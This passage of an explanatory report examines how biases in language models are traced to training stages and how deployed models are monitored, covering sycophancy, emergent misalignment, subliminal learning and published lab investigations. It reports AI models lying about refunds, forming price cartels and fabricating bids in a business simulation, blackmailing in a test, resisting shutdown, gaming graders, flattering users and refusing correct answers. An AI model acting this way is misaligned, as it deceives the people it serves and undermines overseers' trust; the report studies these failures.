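But this fix wouldn't remove every form of sycophancy. The rates above all come from challenges that don't suggest another answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, 96.7% after it, and 82% after DPO with the labels reversed. This weakness was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Gupta and colleagues saw a similar bias appear in OLMo 2. Two behaviours that most people would call sycophancy therefore have different sources within one model. The study covers only students with 7 or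 8 billion weights and one kind of test, so the sources may differ in larger models.

### Side effects outside the subject of the data

An investigator usually starts with training examples on the same subject as the biased answers, but training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on code with security flaws argued for enslaving humans.

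In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time. Fine-tuning on sound advice in the same fields kept the rate below 1%. A developer who noticed a model's hostile answers about politics would have little reason to inspect its medical training data.

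In principle, someone could spot such side effects by reading the data carefully before training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, using 64 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The team asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would produce, and excluded four participants who failed an attention check.

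In 63% of trials, the remaining participants chose a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets produce several of the behaviours. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of trials. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour each dataset was meant to produce as correct, the participating researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

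The 86% figure overstates the model's ability. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was true for 67% of the datasets. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have been right about 67% of the time and beaten the human experts. The model still did much better than people on the stricter scores, which are more informative, so automated screening looks more promising than human review.

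Screening real training data would be harder in one respect, because nobody provides a list of eight possible side effects. In a version of the test without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses for each of 6,575 datasets, and for 19% of them none of the guesses matched the intended behaviour. However, the researchers selected these datasets because they had side effects, and many are deliberately hard to read, so the results don't show how often ordinary post-training data has surprising effects. Such effects can occur in practice. Anthropic found that data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest.

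If an investigator deletes a suspect dataset, retrains the model once and sees the bias disappear, they can't be sure that the deletion was the reason. When Ye and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning, some of the side effects disappeared. Most of the side effects also appeared when the researchers trained five other models on the same data, which suggests that they depend mainly on the data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

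In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait could pass between models even through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue number sequences, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining outputs, without the instruction, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

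If the effect is robust, reading the training data can't rule out a hidden bias. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect isn't robust. The rank of LoRA, the low-rank method from the cross-tuning experiment, is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks, weakly at very low or high ranks, and not at all when they fine-tuned all the weights.

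The effect also depended on the system prompt. With Qwen's default system prompt during both training and testing, the student of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers. When the researchers left the system prompt empty during testing, the figure was at most 13%, compared with 9% before training.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since overturned the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest rank transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so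 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the trait strongly. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA, though full fine-tuning needs far more data.

Feng and colleagues' results don't contradict the other finding, because they tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training and didn't examine whether the trait survives a change of prompt. They also reported each rank at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so an ordinary training run might produce a much smaller effect. Both papers report that the same data can transfer a trait under one set of training choices and not under another. A developer who clears a dataset after one test run could therefore still find the bias in the final model.

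One explanation is that an instruction such as "you love owls" works much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student trained on the teacher's output learns the same vector, even when the trait never shows in its answers. The learning is slow, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples. Like the sycophancy in Olmo 3, the signal seems to build up from many examples that each carry very little of it.

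A student model may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the probabilities of 30 possible answers changed in each student. In 75% of cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, when the teacher's favourite was emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise more than its probability of answering "emerald".

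A student model can even end up with the opposite preference to its teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named the cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The result varied by trait, and students of teachers that hated owls or crimson rarely named them as favourites. But an investigator who looks only for a teacher with the same bias as the student could miss the teacher that the bias came from.

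It's unclear how much subliminal learning contributes to the biases of released models. Most experiments use simple preferences, and when the training data is numbers, the effect is strongest if teacher and student start from the same base model. The Qwen teachers and the Olmo student had different base models, so the sycophancy in Olmo 3 probably spread in some other way. A related effect called phantom transfer is closer to a national slant. Feng and colleagues passed on a preference for the United Kingdom through a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, even after filtering out answers that referred to the country. Later work found that such data contains faint traces of the preference that people and models can often detect, so reading the data carefully may still help in these cases.

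Amjith and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need the training data. It converts the change in a student's weights into the words that the change makes more likely, and it identified the trait of nearly every student. A developer could use it to detect that training had added an unwanted preference, but not to find which data had added it.

### When both stages contribute

A bias is easier to trace if it comes from one stage of training, but emergent misalignment seems to need two. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, as Bhalla and colleagues did, to compare the features of models trained on harmful and on sound advice. Training on harmful advice strengthened features linked to villainous personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features linked to refusals and to being an assistant. Most researchers who hold this two-stage view think that models acquire the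 persona features in pretraining and that fine-tuning only amplifies them.

The features affect behaviour. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the model's rate of misaligned answers to 62%, without any fine-tuning on harmful advice. In some models that had been fine-tuned on such advice, weakening one feature lowered the rate to about 1%.

The models' pretraining data is secret, so to find where the features came from, the researchers searched a million documents from a public web corpus for text that activated them. The top documents included recurring stories about villains and domination. But the researchers didn't pretrain a model without such stories, so the link to pretraining is a correlation. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did, so the form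 of the text apparently mattered as well as its subject.

If this account is right, removing either the persona features or the harmful advice would prevent the behaviour, so both are sources of it. Existing attribution methods mostly examine one stage at a time. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the researchers could calculate influence only for pretrained models. For the largest of these, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal faces separation from its crew. That passage may well have shaped how the model writes about shutdown, but the calculation can't show whether the assistant would have refused without its fine-tuning.

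### Secret data and borrowed answers

These methods can't be used on most commercial models. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a public alternative, describes the data used to align models as largely proprietary. Even developers who release their weights often withhold this data. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reviewed several such models and reports that Alibaba described some of its methods for Qwen 2.5 but published no ready-to-use data. Google used a teacher model to write answers for Gemma but didn't say which one. That omission is serious because the Olmo 3 result showed that the identity of the teachers was the most useful fact about the data.

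A bias may also originate in the training of another model that wrote some of the post-training data. DeepSeek, for example, used its V2.5 and R1 models to write instruction data for V3. If V3 picked up a bias from either model, a search of V3's data might turn up only ordinary-looking answers.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to map the connections between public datasets. Starting from 83 popular post-training datasets, they used language models to read papers, code repositories and other documentation, and found a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. They report that data made from scratch has become rare and that the connections are largely undocumented.

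Developers can therefore inherit material they never chose. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions from a mathematics test called Omni-Math. The dataset's creators had not included the test directly, but the questions had come in through other datasets. Li and colleagues didn't look for social or political biases, but a slanted set of answers could spread in the same way. Their map can also include only the links that someone recorded.

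*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the origin of instruction data is better known than that of pretraining text, because a single organization usually assembles it for a specific purpose. This is fair for data that a company commissioned from its own annotators. It applies less well to answers written by other models, and the paper itself warns that synthetic data complicates this.

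### Are pretraining biases easier to trace?

People who call post-training biases hard to trace often imply that pretraining biases are easier to trace. Stereotypes do leave a visible pattern in the pretraining text, and Yahia and colleagues could predict which ones a model would favour by counting how often words occurred together. No similar count would have revealed the sycophancy in Olmo 3's preference data.

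But even when a bias can be predicted from the text, the documents that caused it may be hard to find. Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights and found that influence was spread over many sequences of text. For the outputs they examined, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total influence. In a corpus of billions of documents, even 1% is too much for anyone to read.

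Attribution methods can also miss a document that matters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark that imitates pretraining data but has known correct answers. In one example, a standard method ranked the true source 582nd out of 1,000 documents, worse than a random ranking would on average. The relevant evidence was in a few tokens, and the method diluted it by averaging over the whole document. Scoring tokens differently might fix this, but it wouldn't help with a bias that a model could learn equally well from thousands of documents.

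Biases have also been hard to trace to larger parts of the corpus. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained without particular parts of Dolma 1.7, every removal raised the StereoSet score for religion. Removing the Flan instruction data, which Dolma includes in its pretraining text, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. Some of these changes are probably noise, because scores for small categories vary a lot between random seeds. The table compares these results with those for Olmo 3.

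| Level of tracing | Stereotypes | Sycophancy when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Early pretraining | Mainly preference training |
| Component | Word patterns predict the bias, but removing one data source has mixed effects | Reversing the two teachers' roles nearly eliminates the bias |
| Single examples | No small set identified | No small set identified |

Tracing a bias to the component responsible worked better in post-training than in pretraining, partly because post-training takes less compute to rerun. Blank and colleagues were able to repeat the DPO stage more than a dozen times with different teachers. A developer with complete records may therefore find a post-training bias easier to trace than a stereotype from the web, at least as far as the dataset or reward signal.

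For outsiders, biases from post-training are harder to trace than biases from pretraining. Most commercial developers keep their pretraining corpora secret, but much of that text comes from the public web, so researchers can study a similar corpus, as Vetter and colleagues did. A company's preference labels, reward models and choice of teacher models have no public substitute, and even the developer may not have kept the rollouts from reinforcement learning.

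## Cases in which a laboratory found the source

Developers occasionally publish investigations that draw on their own reward signals, training outputs and user logs. OpenAI has published two and Anthropic one. In each case, post-training changed a model in a way nobody intended, and the company had to work out which part of the training was responsible. None of the three cases concerns a stereotype or a political slant.

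### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff responded by checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

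A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated again and this time found a pattern in the personality setting, which lets users choose a style of answer. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins 78 times as often as responses in the other settings. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

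The system prompt for the Nerdy personality partly explained the mentions of goblins and gremlins, since it included instructions to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But the mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so staff suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

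That percentage implies at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21). If creature words didn't affect the score, a split that uneven would occur less than 3% of the time. But OpenAI singled out this signal because it looked unusual, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely. We also can't tell from the percentage of datasets how much higher the scores were, though under the reward formula even a small gap can have a large effect.

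The audit can't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward, because answers that mentioned goblins were probably also more playful, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Jargon and expertise are hard to separate in preference data for the same reason. Either way, training made both the goblins and the playful style more common.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. To see whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, a habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so a habit that reinforcement learning has made common can enter the data and become more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's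 fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction suppresses the habit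 without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblin mentions back.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward was the original source is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI doesn't report repeating the training without that reward. By the time of GPT-5.5, the fine-tuning examples may also have been a separate source, in which case removing the reward alone would not have been enough. Since OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, we couldn't tell from a later model without goblins how much each contributed.

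A fondness for goblins is a verbal habit that harms no group, but a social bias could arise by the same mechanism. A reward for one quality also favoured something that happened to accompany it. The habit then spread to conversations where the reward never applied, and entered later training data through the model's own answers. A reward for sounding compassionate, for instance, might favour answers that take one side on immigration, and that slant could spread in the same way.

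### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI noticed an earlier problem much faster but identified its cause less precisely. On Friday 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

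OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, from 2 May, describes several changes, including memory changes and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Another change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

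A made-up example shows how changes that pass their own tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the frank answer leads by 0.15. Raising that weight to 30% cuts the lead to 0.05. A second increase of the same size, to 50%, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, although either increase alone would have left the frank answer ahead.

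OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Restoring the old version showed that the cause lay somewhere in the update, but not which of the changes mattered. Finding that out would have required an experiment such as retraining the model with and without the thumbs signal, and neither account reports one. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because it resembles Shapira and colleagues' explanation of how raters' preferences produce sycophancy, although theirs doesn't fit Olmo 3.

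Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

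The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and testing. A political slant that most users share could pass the test for the same reason.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

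Anthropic's case is closer to emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers it in only two paragraphs of a document of more than 240 pages. Opus 4.7 had received training that focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

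Anthropic doesn't explain how or when it made the discovery, or how large the effect was. Ye and colleagues, who cite only the system card, write that a dataset caused the effect and that the effect came to light after deployment. Anthropic refers to "training" in a passage about the effects of different training environments, so the cause may have been a set of reinforcement learning tasks rather than a collection of example answers.

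Some outside evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs had previously reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, behaved deceptively or sought power, for example by forming price cartels and lying about paying refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and showed no other behaviour of this kind.

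Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. At the "High" effort setting, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7. At "Max", which allows more reasoning, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes both the better conduct and the worse results to the missing training.

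This explanation fits the results, but it relies on comparing two models that also differ in other ways. Opus 4.6 had behaved badly too, so that training can't be the only source of such conduct unless Opus 4.6 received similar training. Andon Labs also noticed that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. When it declined to do something unethical, it tended to cite possible penalties in its reasoning rather than ethics, so its better conduct in the test may not extend to settings where it expects no penalty.

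Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi suspects that removing the practice with adversarial agents caused this too. Anthropic has not tested this publicly, but the same training could plausibly teach a model both to mistrust others and to deceive them.

The better conduct didn't last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had fabricated supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Either a new version of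 that training or other training that rewards results could have brought the behaviour back.

Anthropic has also investigated an older problem, in which Claude 4 chose to blackmail someone in a test scenario. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic lists three hypotheses: training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded this, other training had generalized badly, or safety training had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. It now considers the gaps largely responsible. Under the counterfactual definition, though, the source would be pretraining, because the missing safety training is a remedy that nobody had applied.

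### Would the same methods work for a social or political bias?

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins with a text search. The word is rare in ordinary answers, so counting it gave a close estimate of how often the problem occurred, although someone still had to check whether mentions of frogs were part of it. No single word identifies a political slant, so a developer would need people or another model to judge which side each answer favours.

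If the share of answers favouring one side rose from 50% to 52%, a test with about 10,000 answers from each version of a model would detect the change four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. The judge is a bigger problem than the number of answers. A constant bias in the judge would largely cancel out when comparing the two versions. But if the new version also writes in a different style and that style affects the judge's ratings, the comparison could show a false two-point shift or hide a real one.

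Stereotypes can be even harder to see in logs. A single suggestion that a woman consider nursing looks normal, so the bias becomes visible only across many users or when a tester changes the person's gender and asks again. Benchmarks can measure this bias across many questions. For example, thezvi points to a social-bias test in the Opus 4.8 system card that includes questions whose answers are clear from the passage. Accuracy on these fell from 81% for Opus 4.7 to 72% for Opus 4.8, which thezvi interprets as the model refusing to give correct answers that match a stereotype. Such scores can show that a model's behavior changed, but not which part of training caused the change.

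The personality setting gave OpenAI a clue to the source because one option, Nerdy, corresponded to one reward signal in training. A slant from general preference training would probably appear in every personality. Dividing the logs by language might reveal more, since Anthropic observed that Opus 4.8's answers to contested political questions can shift towards the perspective most associated with the language of the request. But no single reward or dataset corresponds to a language as one did to Nerdy, and the shift could easily come from pretraining text.

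Access to the reward signals would be more useful. A developer could score matched left- and right-leaning statements with each signal, as Fulay and colleagues did with public reward models, and look for one that consistently favours a side. Records of the model's attempts during training are useful mainly when a single attempt looks wrong. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had a model summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag surprising or concerning behaviour. In about one episode in a thousand, it found Opus 4.8 guessing at what would please a grader, where that differed from what the task was for. Such a review would be less likely to spot a slight preference for one country, since each answer could look reasonable by itself.

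Both companies could also retrain their models, but none of these accounts reports the cleanest test, which is to compare two training runs that differ only in the suspected cause. The companies instead relied on comparisons with the next or previous model. That can be enough to fix a product when the behaviour is obvious, but when a bias is subtle, the other differences between two versions could easily outweigh the effect of the suspected cause.

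It also helped that hardly anyone defended the behaviours once they were discovered. Users who share a model's political slant may not notice it, and Hagendorff would deny that a lean to the left is a fault. A developer might therefore receive conflicting complaints about a slant, or none, and have less reason to investigate.

Published cases also don't show how often such investigations succeed, since a company has little reason to publicize one that found nothing. Outside pressure can also influence what companies publish. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that the company had published one at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. In its launch announcement for Opus 4.8, Anthropic presented honesty as one of the model's most prominent improvements but didn't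 mention the training it had removed. The system card discloses the shift in political answers between languages in one sentence and gives no cause, though this shift is much closer to a political bias than the goblin case is.

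## How deployed models are monitored for bias

OpenAI could track its goblin problem by counting how often a word appeared. To monitor a released model for social or political bias, someone has to choose a measure, collect conversations, grade them, compare the results between groups or versions, and decide how large a difference calls for action. They can do all of this without knowing which part of training caused the bias.

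Monitoring practice is still immature. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. Participants had no trusted standards to follow and often didn't know what to measure. The problems they raised apply to all monitoring, including for bias.

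### Choosing a measure

An obvious measure of bias in a hiring tool is the share of applicants it recommends from each group, but averaging that share across positions can hide a bias. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led audit of pymetrics, a platform that scores job applicants' assessments. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities in aggregate outcomes. The Stanford team instead compared groups within each position. If Asian applicants had advanced at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, about 29,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

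An overall average can hide bias. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants from group X and 50% from group Y for one job, and 30% from X and 20% from Y for another. If a third of X's applicants and two-thirds of Y's apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the tool recommends 40% of each group overall, even though Y's rate is 10 percentage points lower for both jobs. A chatbot's biases in different languages or uses could cancel out in the same way.

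The 29,000 figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The best-performing group for each position sets the standard, so chance differences count as shortfalls too. The total also grows with the number of applications a group sends.

People disagree even about what to measure when monitoring political bias. One option is to ask users. In the Stanford study that Harrison describes, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, which is harder to dismiss than complaints from one party. Developers mostly prefer written criteria, which they can apply to thousands of answers without recruiting anyone.

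### Real conversations and paired prompts

Real conversations show what people use a model for, but they are a poor basis for comparing how it treats different groups of users, because the groups ask different things. If women ask more medical questions than men do, and the model is cautious about medicine, women will get more cautious answers on average even if the model ignores gender. The developer also usually doesn't know which users are women.

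Deployed models can be tested for bias with paired prompts. A tester writes two versions of a request that differ in one detail, sends both many times, and compares the answers. If two CVs differ only in the name, any consistent difference in the model's ratings comes from the name. But the gender or race that the tester had in mind may not be the cause, since names also suggest age and class.

Dialect pairs take more work because the tester must keep the meaning fixed while changing the wording. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji did this in their study of four varieties of English (Smith, 2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*).

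Pairs of political prompts are the hardest to interpret. A tester might ask for one essay supporting a Democratic health policy and another supporting a Republican one. The two essays should differ because the arguments do, and one side may have better evidence on a particular point. The grader therefore has to judge whether the model made an equal effort for both.

### Grading the answers

Few organizations can pay people to read tens of thousands of answers, so developers usually have another language model grade them against written instructions. The grader has its own biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as graders, for example, the models chose the flattering answer far more often than people did.

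Anthropic has a way to grade real conversations that takes little compute, although it uses it to detect misuse rather than bias. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, prompting the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

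That error rate would be a serious problem for a rare bias. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is biased, and a monitor again catches 78% of biased conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would catch 78 of the 100 biased ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. Reviewers can handle this many flags if the monitor also ranks them well. But a model that classifies its own slant as neutral would presumably rank slanted answers low, and many biases don't show in any single conversation.

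### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses about 10% of requests, and a developer wants to know whether it refuses one group more often than another. For a test with 80% power (a real gap of the chosen size triggers an alarm four times out of five) and a 5% significance level (no gap triggers one 5% of the time), the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

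where p is the base rate and d the gap. The 16 comes from the spread of the measured gap, whose standard deviation is √(2p(1 − p)/n). The true gap has to be about 2.8 times as large as this: 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Squaring 2.8 and doubling it gives 15.7.

With a base rate of 10%, p(1 − p) is 0.09. Detecting a gap of 2 points, or 0.02, takes 16 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 3,600 cases per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap a quarter as large takes 16 times as many cases. The table gives the number of cases per group.

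| Base rate | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | Half-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 576 | 3,600 | 57,600 |
| 30% | 1,344 | 8,400 | 134,400 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Paired prompts can reduce these numbers a lot, because only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the gap. If s is the share of such pairs and d is the gap, the test needs about 8s/d² pairs. For example, if the model refuses only the first version in 3% of pairs and only the second in 1%, then s is 0.04 and d is 0.02. The test then needs about 800 pairs, or 1,600 answers instead of 7,200.

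The saving disappears if the model's answers to the same request vary a lot. If refusals of the two versions in a pair were independent, 18% of pairs would differ at a 10% refusal rate, and the formula would again give 3,600 pairs. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each version several times and comparing the averages.

### False alarms and thresholds

A developer that monitors 20 groups on 10 measures makes 200 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about 10 of them will raise an alarm even if the model has no bias. Weekly checks would produce about 500 false alarms a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

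The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, the level for each falls from 5% to 0.025%, and detecting a 2-point gap at a 10% base rate takes about 9,000 cases per group instead of 3,600. A milder remedy limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of comparisons, and acts on that one and all those before it. *VIBE* (2026), a test of models that process speech, uses a correction of this kind. Developers can also repeat the test with new answers. Each false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring at the original level, so of 10 false alarms, an average of 0.5 would remain.

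Large samples, by contrast, can make trivial gaps statistically significant. With 10 million cases per group, a gap of 0.04 points would usually be significant, but few people would want to retrain a model over it. Developers therefore need to decide in advance how large a gap matters. Participants in the NIST workshops called for such thresholds, and for baselines to measure changes against. Some also had no plan for responding to anomalies that a monitor found. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks as open questions.

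Baselines are especially hard to set with real traffic, because users change as well as models. One-sided answers might become more common before an election only because people ask more partisan questions. Developers can separate changes in the model from changes in its users by running a fixed set of prompts on both the old and new versions, if they have kept the old one.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

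OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 in "thinking" mode grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias.

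The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on angry ones, and angry liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI's own reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero, so part of each score may reflect how strict the grader is.

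The journalist Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the details of the test don't match the company's talk of objectivity. He has a point, since the five faults mostly describe a conversational manner, and a model could avoid all of them while getting its facts wrong.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so if 1% of responses dealt with politics, up to 1% of those could be biased. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

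The estimate also requires a large sample and a very accurate grader. Even a perfect grader would have to find no bias in about 30,000 responses to rule out a rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 responses would give a rate of 0.1%, ten times higher, even if no response were biased. OpenAI reports neither the sample size nor the grader's error rate on real traffic. The grader presumably flagged only clear cases, so it would have missed a slight lean spread over many answers.

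### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

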